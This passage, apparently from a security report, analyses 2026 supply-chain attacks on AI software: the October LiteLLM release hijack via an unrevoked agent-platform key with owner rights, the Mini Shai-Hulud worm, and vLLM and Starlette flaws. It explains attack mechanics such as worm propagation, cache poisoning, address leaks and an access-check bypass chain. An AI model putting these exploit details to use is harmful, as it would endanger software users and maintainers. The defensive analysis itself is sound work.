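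For PyPI, this meant trusted publishing. The project's owners tell PyPI which automated job, in which repository, may publish the package. When that job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement against the owners' instructions and issues an upload token that works for a few minutes. The pipeline needs no stored PyPI token, so an attacker can't copy one from there. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, written after the March attack, claims that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely".

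That is a fair description of the March method, as long as the project also cancels its old tokens. But PyPI will accept whatever the named job uploads, so the package's safety now depends on who can change the job.

The new pipeline also signed Docker images, according to the security company Penligent, and LiteLLM said it was adding provenance records, which state where and how a file was built. LiteLLM said the aim was to let users "independently verify that a release came from us". The malicious release in October came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

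### A key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's account of the October attack begins on 27 May, when somebody added a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool the company used to run AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but according to Jensen and Wang, who wrote the company's analysis, nobody revoked the master key.

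Removing a key from a public page doesn't delete copies that people have already made, and the old version of a file can stay reachable on GitHub after someone overwrites it. Jensen and Wang link to the old version of this file. Only revoking the key would have made it useless. It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the agent platform.

On 8 September, during that time, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, which gives an outside auditor's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period. Customers often ask suppliers for such reports, but this one evidently did not lead anyone to find the live key.

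### An agent with an owner's rights

The experimental agent platform's agents wrote code and submitted it as pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody normally reviews before they enter the main code. The platform needed a GitHub token to do this, and LiteLLM had given it one belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token came from GitHub's command-line tool and carried the owner's full rights.

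The agents needed permission only to suggest changes to some code, but their token also let them rewrite any repository and turn off the rules about who must approve a change. Anyone who got into the platform could take the token and do the same without manipulating an AI model.

Two-factor login did not help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the person has passed the second check. Jensen and Wang add that the token was exempt from the repeated login that GitHub otherwise requires before sensitive changes to an organisation.

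A separate account for the agents, with permission to propose changes in a few repositories, would have given the attacker much less access. Even with such an account, adding code to a side branch can start automated jobs that may have access to secrets. An agent's token should not allow the agent to edit those jobs' instructions unless that is its task.

### Eleven days inside GitHub

At 22:11 UTC on 10 October, the attacker added code to throwaway branches in two of LiteLLM's repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). This started jobs that sent the secrets they could access to an outside address. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later.

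The stolen data included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and tokens for several other internal systems. LiteLLM had evidently left these tokens where its pipelines could access them. The March repairs had focused on credentials for publishing packages, but a powerful GitHub token worked just as well for publishing them.

*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) supports the 10 October date, reporting that the security company Socket had also found the jobs. Socket published this finding on 23 October, the same day as LiteLLM's analysis.

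LiteLLM initially gave a different explanation. On 21 October, it suspected that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet, according to a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Jensen and Wang say that some of the early statements were wrong or incomplete and that their analysis replaces them. The company's first-day count of three compromised engineer accounts is still consistent with their analysis if the count included the owner's account.

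### Why two approvals were not enough

LiteLLM keeps its release instructions in a separate repository called project-releaser. The attacker wanted these instructions to fetch LiteLLM's code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker first used the stolen accounts to try to pass the change off as normal work, but the repository's approval rules prevented this. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off and push the change directly.

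The attacker still had to start the release and get it approved. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them, because it wanted to publish more often for a while and add bug fixes to older versions. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

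A two-person rule is meant to stop one person from acting alone, but GitHub can check only that two accounts took part, so one thief with tokens for two accounts can satisfy it. The office device was a better safeguard because nobody could copy it over the internet, and tokens stolen from two engineers would not have got past it.

The relaxed rule made the release less conspicuous, but the owner's token alone would probably have been enough for the attack. Jensen and Wang point out that an organisation owner could have weakened or removed the approval requirement. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid leaving more noticeable entries in the logs.

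The attacker had held the tokens since 10 October and published the malicious version in the same week that LiteLLM relaxed the rule. The attacker may have been watching for a chance to publish, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

The changes to the release repository took place between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, and at least half an hour passed between the last change and publication. An alarm that went off whenever an owner disabled a protection rule might have been enough to catch the attack in that time, if somebody had been awake to answer it, but the changes were made between three and four in the morning in California.

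### What the release did

SafeDep, another security company, examined the PyPI release the same day. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the malware was in all seven of the release's ready-built packages for Linux, macOS and Windows. As with version 1.82.8 in March, the planted code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. Security companies had publicly described the March method, so the resemblance does not show that the same people were responsible.

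The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the tokens of AI tools. It also targeted the AI provider keys stored in the LiteLLM proxy's database. A second program ran in the background and checked every hour for more code to run.

This complicated the clean-up because the installer, pip, is itself a Python program, so using it to install a clean version could start the malware again. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* told readers to delete the planted files first, then install version 1.106.2 and replace every secret the machine could reach.

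The pipeline also put the malicious version into LiteLLM's official Docker images, whose users had been safe in March. The malicious images went out under the label v1.107.0 and the moving labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", which many deployments follow automatically. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

### How long people could install it

The times below come mostly from The Hacker News. The time at which LiteLLM found out comes from Jensen and Wang.

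| Time (UTC) | What happened on 21 October |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the release pipeline |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
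| shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed the bad images or pointed their labels to clean ones |

The PyPI version was therefore available for about 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the Docker images for up to 2 hours and 34 minutes. A company that checks only its PyPI installations, or only the period up to 13:23, could miss an infected image.

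Outsiders spotted the October attack much sooner than the one in March. Machluf reported it about 27 minutes after publication, while the first report in March took 79 minutes. PyPI then took about as long as before to quarantine the package, 77 minutes from the first report compared with 73 in March.

The delay was partly because LiteLLM learned of the attack nearly an hour after Machluf reported it, just before six in the morning in California. The images took longest because staff had to wake the people with access to the company's Docker store.

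The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). That is roughly 470 a minute, compared with about 780 in March. The drop is only weak evidence that more users were pinning their versions by October, because different organisations made the two counts and LiteLLM's overall traffic may have changed.

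About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. The attacker had also mainly looked for keys to AI providers inside LiteLLM's own systems, so access to other people's AI accounts was probably one of the main aims. A company that first heard of the attack when the images were taken down had at most about two hours to replace its cloud credentials before this testing.

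### What a signature and a provenance record prove

To sign a file, a publisher computes its fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. If someone changes the file afterwards, or signs a fake with another key, the check fails. The check doesn't show whether the file was harmless when the publisher signed it.

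LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. Before the attack, it told users to check its Docker images against a public key taken from a fixed point in the code's history, as the release notes in *pypi litellm 1.87.3* show. This is a good way for users to make sure they have the right key, but it would not have caught a malicious image that LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed with that key.

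A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file was made. It can name the automated job that built the file, the job's repository and the exact state of the code. If LiteLLM's users had required such a record in March, the malicious versions would have failed the check, because the attackers had uploaded them directly and no LiteLLM job had built them.

In October the right job ran in the right place, so a record that named only the job would have looked normal. The clue was a hyphen in the name of the repository the job fetched its code from. A record could expose this if it also listed the fetched code and somebody had set a rule that the code must come from "BerriAI/litellm". The rule would matter because even a careful person reading the record might well miss one hyphen.

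| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| How the release reached PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen token | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Version on GitHub | No matching release | A matching label, but different contents |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious |
| Would trusted publishing have blocked it? | Yes, with old tokens cancelled | No |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |

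GitHub had a v1.107.0 tag in October, but Singh found that it pointed to code with its version set to 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI matched a later state of LiteLLM's main code, apart from five edited files and a missing folder that held the malware.

Four of the five edits were harmless and also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate version 1.106.2. A program that raised an alarm whenever a package differed from its public source would therefore have flagged good releases too, and users might have learned to ignore it. The fifth edit added one line to the build settings to copy the malicious folder into the finished package. That line was not in LiteLLM's public code. SafeDep could find it because it compared the files themselves, which a signature check does not do.

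### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. It also cut the trusted links between the registries and GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). With those links in place, PyPI would have kept accepting releases from the compromised pipeline. Jensen and Wang say the company then began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think were stolen.

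On 30 October LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which addresses why the March repairs had not prevented the new attack. Much of the explanation was already in the company's earlier analysis. The repairs separated the pipeline's jobs and reduced the use of stored publishing credentials, but the owner's account controlled the whole setup. That account's token was in an experimental agent tool outside the release process, so better isolation of the release jobs could not protect it.

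The company replaced the key that signed its Docker images on 23 October. Since 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, it has signed releases with a method usually called keyless signing. The release job proves its identity to a certificate service and receives a certificate valid for only a few minutes. It signs with a temporary key and then discards it, so LiteLLM no longer has a permanent signing key that an attacker could steal. Users check a release by looking at which job the certificate names.

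This removes a real risk, but it would probably not have stopped the October attack. The instructions for version 1.114.0-dev.1, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) on 4 December, tell users to check that the signature came from the release job on the main branch of project-releaser, the repository the attacker altered. Someone who again gained an owner's rights and changed that job could produce a malicious image with the expected signature. Protection against a repeat depends on controlling who can change the release job and on requiring a second approval that an owner's token can't switch off.

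On 2 November, LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of versions that it will support for longer. The schedule is relevant to the October attack because the company had relaxed its approval rule in order to release more often.

Some of LiteLLM's other security work deals with accidental flaws, which played no part in its account of the break-in. Since 12 November, fixes for the most severe flaws have been available from a private registry before the company publishes them, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit systems not yet updated. On 23 November, LiteLLM reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had finished reviewing its code, and promised a series of fixes over the following three to four weeks.

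## Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026: malicious code that spreads between packages

On 11 May 2026, between the two attacks on LiteLLM, a worm began publishing malicious versions of JavaScript and Python packages. It started with TanStack, a family of free libraries for building websites, and by the next day it had spread to about 170 packages, including the official libraries of the French AI company Mistral. Wiz (2026) attributes the attack with high confidence to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM.

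The worm's forerunner, Shai-Hulud, was named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. It compromised more than 500 npm packages in September 2025, including some from the security company CrowdStrike, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes how it stole developers' credentials, logged in to npm as them, and published infected versions of their other packages. The smaller "Mini" version first appeared in April 2026, in packages from the software company SAP.

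### How the code spreads

The cycle begins when a developer's machine or a build server installs an infected package. The malicious code runs during installation and searches the machine for credentials. If it finds any that allow publishing, it looks up which other packages the victim can publish, adds itself to them, raises their version numbers and uploads them (Silva, *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, for the security company Aikido). Other people's installers then fetch the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

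In the TanStack packages, the attackers put part of the mechanism in an added dependency, which npm fetched from GitHub. They marked it as optional, which means npm continues if it fails to install. The dependency ran the malicious code and then failed by design, so the overall installation could still look normal.

How fast such a worm spreads depends heavily on how many packages each developer can publish. Suppose that every five infected packages infect, on average, one new developer who also publishes packages (an invented figure). If each developer can publish only one package, the first victim leads to 0.2 new victims and those lead to 0.04 more, so the worm soon dies out.

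Now suppose the same developers work in teams of ten, and each team has ten packages that any member can publish. There are still as many packages as developers, but the worm now infects ten packages with each stolen token, leading to two new victims. If those two belong to different teams that the worm has not reached, the number of new victims doubles each round.

| Round | Total infected, one package per developer | Total infected, teams of ten |
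|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 70 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 150 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 310 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 630 |

A round can take only minutes, because build servers install packages automatically. In practice, the doubling slows as registries remove packages and the worm reaches teams it has already infected.

When several people can publish a package, thieves also have more people to steal from. Seven people could publish TanStack's packages. If each independently had a 1% chance of having a token stolen in a given month, the chance of at least one theft would be 6.8%, and a thief could do the same damage with any of the seven tokens.

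### How the worm got into TanStack

The attackers infected TanStack without needing a maintainer's token. Tanner Linsley, TanStack's founder, explained how in an account written the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces.

On the morning of 11 May, an outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code. To measure how the change would affect the size of the finished packages, one of TanStack's automated jobs built and ran the outsider's code. The job's author had tried to limit its permissions, but it could still write to a cache of downloaded packages that it shared with the job that publishes TanStack's releases. The outsider's code left altered files in that cache. The outsider then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.

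Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted two ordinary changes from other people, and each started the release job. The job loaded the altered files, which took the short-lived identity token that trusted publishing relies on. Both runs failed their tests and never reached the publishing step, but the malicious code itself uploaded 84 versions of 42 packages in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives the same figure.

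As in LiteLLM's October attack, neither trusted publishing nor a provenance record helped, because the upload came from the project's own release job. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reviewed npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found that attackers had published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted pipelines.

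GitHub, which also runs npm, has since closed much of this route. In June 2026 it limited how less trusted jobs can change caches that other jobs use, as GitHub reports in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. Its standard tool for fetching code now refuses outsiders' code in the kind of job TanStack used, unless the project opts out. In May npm introduced staged publishing, which holds an upload until a person approves it with a second login factor. This would probably have stopped the TanStack uploads, but projects have to turn it on.

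### Half an hour to detect, hours to remove

TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases. Linsley writes that an outside researcher raised the alarm within about 20 minutes, though in his timeline the warning came at around 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first upload. He thinks TanStack was lucky because the malicious code broke the tests, which drew attention to it. A more careful attacker might have kept publishing for hours.

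Removing the packages took longer. npm does not let owners withdraw a version that other packages depend on, which keeps those packages from breaking. Nearly all of the infected TanStack packages had dependants, so the maintainers could only mark the infected versions as deprecated and ask npm to remove them. This left the versions installable for hours more. The rule therefore delayed the removal of the packages that could reach people as nested dependencies.

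Even a half-hour warning would have been too late for Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The malicious code ran on its build servers at 19:21, less than two minutes after the first upload, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken but missed one. Attackers used that one to copy all the company's code repositories, starting on 14 May, and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found no evidence that the attackers had accessed customers' production systems, and the security company Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code that users receive.

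Revoking a stolen GitHub token could put the owner's files at risk. On some developers' machines, the worm installed a program that checked every minute whether the token still worked. If the owner had revoked it, the program tried to delete the owner's files. Wiz therefore advises people to remove this program before they revoke any credentials. The worm also left files in the settings folders of Claude Code and the editor VS Code. Uninstalling the infected package does not remove these files, so people should check those folders too.

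### How many packages, and how many that worked

Silva listed 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages while the attack was still going on. The security company Mend later counted 403 versions of 172 packages across npm and PyPI, in an article also called *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*. Some of the difference comes from versions missing from Silva's list, which included 83 of TanStack's 84.

The number of versions is a poor measure of the damage. A single package, @beproduct/nestjs-auth, accounts for 18 of the versions on Silva's list. Another 75, about a fifth of the list, are versions of npm packages from Mistral and UiPath, an automation software company. The malicious code in these versions did not work. Wiz blames a bug in the worm, and Mistral found that its npm packages referred to a file that did not exist. Both companies still had to deal with somebody else publishing under their names.

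### Mistral, Guardrails AI and smaller AI tools

Mistral (2026) reports that the worm reached the company through one developer's device and that it found no effect on its wider infrastructure. Malicious versions of Mistral's three JavaScript packages were on npm from 22:45 UTC on 11 May until 01:53 the next morning, according to GitLab's public database of security advisories.

The Python library, mistralai, was the more serious case because its malicious version worked. The attackers uploaded version 2.4.6 to PyPI shortly after midnight, and it stayed there for around three hours. On Linux, the planted code ran whenever a program imported the library. It downloaded a second program that collected credentials, including the contents of password managers. The attackers named this program after transformers, a popular library from the AI company Hugging Face, so it would have looked normal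 on a machine used for AI work.

Mistral did not make version 2.4.6. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), its repository contained no such release and no release job had run. The project already used trusted publishing, but the upload bypassed it, which suggests that an old token or another credential could still be used to publish the library.

PyPI responded by quarantining the whole mistralai project, including the clean versions. GitLab's advisory, dated 18 May, still describes the project as quarantined. A build that fetched the library from PyPI could therefore have failed even if the company had never installed the malicious version.

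The other Python package was guardrails-ai, a framework for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. An attacker published version 0.10.1 at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The attacker had a GitHub token stolen from an employee. The token could only start automated jobs, and the attacker used it to start them across the project's repositories. These jobs exposed the secrets needed to publish the package, according to the project's advisory, as summarised by the security company Gurucul.

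UiPath's 66 packages included toolkits for building AI agents. The worm also got into several small packages whose names suggest MCP servers, such as cmux-agent-mcp and nextmove-mcp. Some of these probably never had many users, but even an obscure MCP server can give an attacker a way onto a developer's machine, as FutureSearch's mostly retired one did in March.

### OpenAI, twice in six weeks

OpenAI has confirmed that two of the year's npm compromises reached it, the first being the attack on axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March one of the company's automated jobs downloaded and ran the malicious version 1.14.1. The job prepared OpenAI's Mac apps for release, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and had access to the certificate that proves the apps come from OpenAI. Someone who stole the certificate could have signed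 a fake ChatGPT app with it.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update. It also found two mistakes in the job's settings: the job identified an outside component by a movable label, as many of Trivy's users had done, instead of a fixed fingerprint, and it had no minimum age for new packages.

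The malicious TanStack versions appeared three days after that deadline. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that they infected two employees' devices and that the attackers took "limited credential material" from some of the company's internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company replaced its certificates again and asked Mac users to install another update by 12 June. It found no evidence that attackers had reached user data or altered its software, and no misuse of the stolen credentials.

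After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum package age, a setting that makes installers ignore versions published too recently. The two employees' devices did not have it yet. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download, which is plausible given how quickly researchers found the malicious TanStack versions.

Santos-Grueiro tested the same idea on 41 malicious versions from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026. Half were online for no more than 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait 40. These figures may overstate how well waiting works, because they cover only attacks that somebody discovered and reported, and a malicious release that nobody notices will outlast any waiting period. The wait also has to be strict, but by default, recent versions of the installer pnpm still accept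 a newer release if no older one fits.

A waiting period also delays security fixes. GitHub says that since July 2026 Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, has waited three days before suggesting an ordinary new version but still proposes security fixes immediately.

### Why LiteLLM was unaffected

LiteLLM connects programs to Mistral's models, so its users had good reason to worry about mistralai 2.4.6. LiteLLM told them they did not need to do anything, because its code sends requests to Mistral over the web and never installs or imports Mistral's library.

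A program can call Mistral's service by sending requests directly, in which case Mistral's code runs on Mistral's computers and the program receives only an answer. Many programmers use a provider's library to avoid writing the requests themselves. Mistral's library is code published under Mistral's name that runs on the customer's own machine, where it can read whatever the program can read. It also brings its own dependencies.

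Calling the service directly still leaves some risk. Attackers who broke into the service could read the prompts and keys that customers send to it, though they would not automatically get access to the customers' files. A malicious release of httpx, the general-purpose library LiteLLM needs for web requests, could also infect LiteLLM. But LiteLLM uses httpx for every provider, so there is one such library to watch instead of one for each provider.

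LiteLLM could give a firm answer because it knew both what its software installed and what the malicious code needed to run. Installing mistralai 2.4.6 did not trigger the malware, so it would have been enough to show that no program imported the library. The TanStack packages' malicious code ran during installation, so a company checking for them had to search the full list of packages on its developers' machines and build servers, including nested ones that its programs never used.

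LiteLLM's answer applied only to its own software. A customer who had separately installed and imported mistralai 2.4.6 was still exposed, and the malware could have taken the provider keys that LiteLLM was using on the same machine. LiteLLM told users to check with a single command that shows whether mistralai is installed and which version it is.

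## vLLM and ShadowMQ: flaws in bundled and copied code

After attackers published the false Mistral library in May, people could check for it by searching their list of installed packages for one name. Some outside code isn't on that list, because another package contains it or a programmer copied it into the project by hand. These omissions mostly matter when the flaw is accidental. A company can run such code for years and have no easy way to tell that a published warning about it applies to its servers.

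### A video link sent to vLLM

vLLM is a program that serves language models, which means that it loads a model onto an organisation's own hardware and answers requests from other software. Programmers download it more than 3 million times a month, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*. On 2 February 2026 its developers disclosed a weakness that let an outsider take over a vLLM server by sending it a link to a specially made video. Its number in the international catalogue of known flaws is CVE-2026-22778. It affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and has a severity of 9.8 out of 10 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software.

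The most serious error was three layers below vLLM:

```
vLLM                          downloads the video
└── OpenCV                    opens the video file
    └── FFmpeg 5.1            decodes the pictures
        └── JPEG2000 decoder  contains the memory flaw
```

Some models accept video as well as text. When a user sends such a model a link to a video, vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, a widely used image library. OpenCV then passes it to FFmpeg, free software that many programs use to read audio and video. FFmpeg can read many formats, including JPEG2000, an image format that most vLLM users have probably never sent to a language model.

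A JPEG2000 picture can store brightness in full detail and colour in less, so the colour data needs less memory. Labels in the file identify which data is which. FFmpeg's decoder used these labels without checking the sizes, so false labels could make it write the brightness data into the smaller space reserved for colour. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory that the program was using for other things. An attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes make the program run commands.

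Operating systems make this harder by placing a program's data at random positions in memory each time it starts, so an attacker has to guess where the data is. vLLM weakened this defence through an unrelated error message. When someone sent it a broken image, the image library PIL produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the whole message to the sender. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that this cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. Four billion is roughly 2^32 and 8 is 2^3, so the message revealed about 29 of the 32 bits of randomness.

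By default, vLLM accepts requests without a password or key from anyone who can connect to it. Servers that required a key were exposed too, because one route processed requests before checking the key. But the flaw affected only servers running a video model, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Servers running a text-only model had the same flawed decoder installed but never used it, a difference security specialists call reachability.

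As of 3 February, the day after publication, the official record listed no known exploitation. But it marked the flaw as one attackers could exploit automatically, so the lack of known attacks was little reason to delay the update.

### Why the dependency list stops at OpenCV

FFmpeg is a bundled library here, meaning that a package contains its code but does not list it as a dependency. A proposed change on GitHub (2026) shows that vLLM's list of common requirements includes opencv-python-headless, the edition of OpenCV for machines without a screen. The list does not include FFmpeg.

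A dependency list tells an installer what else to fetch. The people who publish OpenCV for Python have already compiled FFmpeg and put the resulting files into their package, so they don't need to list it. According to OpenCV's instructions, its packages already contain the compiled program and users do not have to install it separately. This spares users from compiling such software on every machine, which would be slow and would often fail. But it also means that a company's list of packages ends at OpenCV and omits FFmpeg, unless OpenCV's package includes a list of its own contents.

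A lockfile has the same gap. It records the checksum of the OpenCV package, which pins the exact copy of FFmpeg inside, but the lockfile doesn't list FFmpeg's name or version.

FFmpeg's JPEG2000 flaw was probably public long before vLLM's developers wrote about it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), published on 9 September 2025, describes the same kind of flaw, in the same part of the file format, in all FFmpeg versions before 8.0. vLLM's advisory does not mention that CVE number, and in places it attributes the flaw to libopenjp2, a separate library for the same format. But the descriptions match so closely that they very likely concern one flaw. If so, it had been public for 146 days when the vLLM advisory appeared, and a security team that searched its package lists for FFmpeg during those months would not have found its vLLM servers.

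Updating the operating system would not have helped either. Linux systems often have their own copy of FFmpeg, which the system's publisher maintains. By 21 October 2025, the publisher of Ubuntu, a popular Linux system, had fixed the flaw in its 24.04 edition. It had decided against fixing three older editions because the change was "too intrusive", according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025). But OpenCV's Python package uses its own bundled copy of FFmpeg, so a vLLM server installed in the usual way would have kept decoding video with that copy, even on a fully updated Ubuntu 24.04 machine.

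A fix to a bundled library has to pass through several groups. FFmpeg's developers correct the code, OpenCV's publishers build a new package with the corrected FFmpeg, vLLM's developers require the new OpenCV, and the company using vLLM installs the updated version. OX Security reports that vLLM's developers moved to an OpenCV release that they considered fixed.

An update to OpenCV's bundled copy of FFmpeg can fail without anyone noticing. On 6 January 2026, OpenCV's publishers changed their build instructions to use FFmpeg 8.0.1. According to a bug report on GitHub, a user then unpacked version 4.13.0.92 of the finished package, whose files were dated 5 February, and found FFmpeg 5.1 still inside. The user suspected that the automated build had reused an old stored environment. Security scanners found 14 known flaws in any Docker image that included the package.

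The old version number doesn't prove that the JPEG2000 flaw was still there, because maintainers sometimes add a single fix to an old version, as Ubuntu did with its copy of FFmpeg 6.1.1. But someone who relied on OpenCV's version number, or even its public build instructions, would have been wrong about which FFmpeg they were running. The user found the actual version by looking at the file names in the package. Scanners that examine files can do this automatically, but those that only compare package names with a list of warnings will miss the bundled version.

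Some developers have removed FFmpeg altogether. A code change shown on SemanticDiff replaces every OpenCV package in a project's Docker image with one built without FFmpeg, to get rid of FFmpeg's flaws. The April 2026 proposal for vLLM would make OpenCV an optional extra for people who want video. Text-only servers would then not include FFmpeg, so their operators would not need to work out whether its flaws were reachable.

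### The leaked address returns

vLLM's repair of the error message did not last. In January 2026 the developers wrote a function that removes memory addresses from error messages, and they applied it at four places in the code that handles requests in OpenAI's format. Six days later they added code for requests in Anthropic's format, and this code sent back the raw errors. Further additions in March and May did the same. By 26 May there were five such places, as the security researcher Kai Aizen reported in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026).

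The advisory, published on 13 July, lists versions up to 0.23.0 as affected and rates the leak at only 5.3, because an attacker who has the address still needs a second flaw to run commands. FFmpeg's decoder had supplied one in February, and vLLM relies on plenty of other complicated code for reading images, sound and video. Aizen suggested passing every outgoing error through a single filter, so that programmers would not have to remember to add the protection to new code.

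### LiteLLM and Starlette, a nested flaw in real attacks

There were no recorded attacks using vLLM's video flaw when it became public. Attackers have, however, exploited CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web framework Starlette. LiteLLM, vLLM and many other AI programs depend on Starlette, mostly through FastAPI, a framework built on top of it. Researchers discovered the Starlette flaw while examining vLLM, according to SecWest's *BadHost*.

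A web request contains the path of the page and, separately, the name of the host, both written by the sender. Starlette used the path to choose which code should handle the request. But when a program needed the full address, Starlette joined the host name and the path without checking the host name. Starlette's maintainer, Marcelo Trylesinski, explains in *CVE-2026-48710* that a false host name could therefore produce an address with a different path from the real one.

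This is harmful only if a program uses the rebuilt address for something important. LiteLLM used it to decide whether a request needed a key, so an attacker could make LiteLLM's access check treat a request as one for an unprotected page while Starlette delivered it to a protected one. LiteLLM's developers published their own advisory on 16 June under a separate number, CVE-2026-49468. They fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0, according to PT Security's *PT-2026-50152* (2026).

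One of LiteLLM's protected features, which lets users test an MCP server before saving its settings, had a serious flaw of its own. Those settings can include the command that starts the server, and LiteLLM ran whatever command it received. Anyone with a valid key to the gateway could therefore run commands on the machine (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, has a severity score of 8.7.

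On 1 June researchers at Horizon3.ai, a security testing company, confirmed that an attacker with no key could combine the two problems to get past the access check, run commands on the gateway and take the AI providers' keys stored there. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* rates the combination 10 out of 10.

| Flaw | Whose code | Its part in the attack | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
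| CVE-2026-48710 | Starlette | Rebuilds the address from an unchecked host name | Starlette 1.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-49468 | LiteLLM | Relies on that address when checking for a key | LiteLLM 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM | Runs any command sent to the MCP test feature | LiteLLM 1.83.7 |

A company that installed LiteLLM 1.83.7 in May fixed the command flaw. But unless it also updated Starlette, an attacker might still have been able to reach other management features without a key until it upgraded to LiteLLM 1.84.0.

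CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added LiteLLM's command flaw on 8 June, in an alert that did not include Starlette's flaw (CISA, 2026). It added Starlette's flaw on 2 September, 99 days after public disclosure, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

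According to the September entry shown in stack.watch's *Host Header Validation Bypass in Starlette <1.0.1 Leading to Routing Bypass*, attackers could combine Starlette's flaw with LiteLLM's command flaw. The entry is good evidence that attackers have used each flaw, but it does not establish that they used the two together, or that the victims of the Starlette flaw were running LiteLLM rather than one of the many other programs built on Starlette.

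Starlette's advisory gave the flaw a moderate score of 6.5, which SecWest considers far too low given the programs affected. Starlette's maintainer can't know what every application does with the rebuilt address, and many do nothing risky with it. But somebody who runs LiteLLM could easily put off fixing a flaw rated moderate in a framework two levels down, even though on their machine it removes the protection around another flaw that lets attackers run commands. A nested dependency's score is a poor guide to the danger in a particular application until somebody checks how that application uses the dependency.

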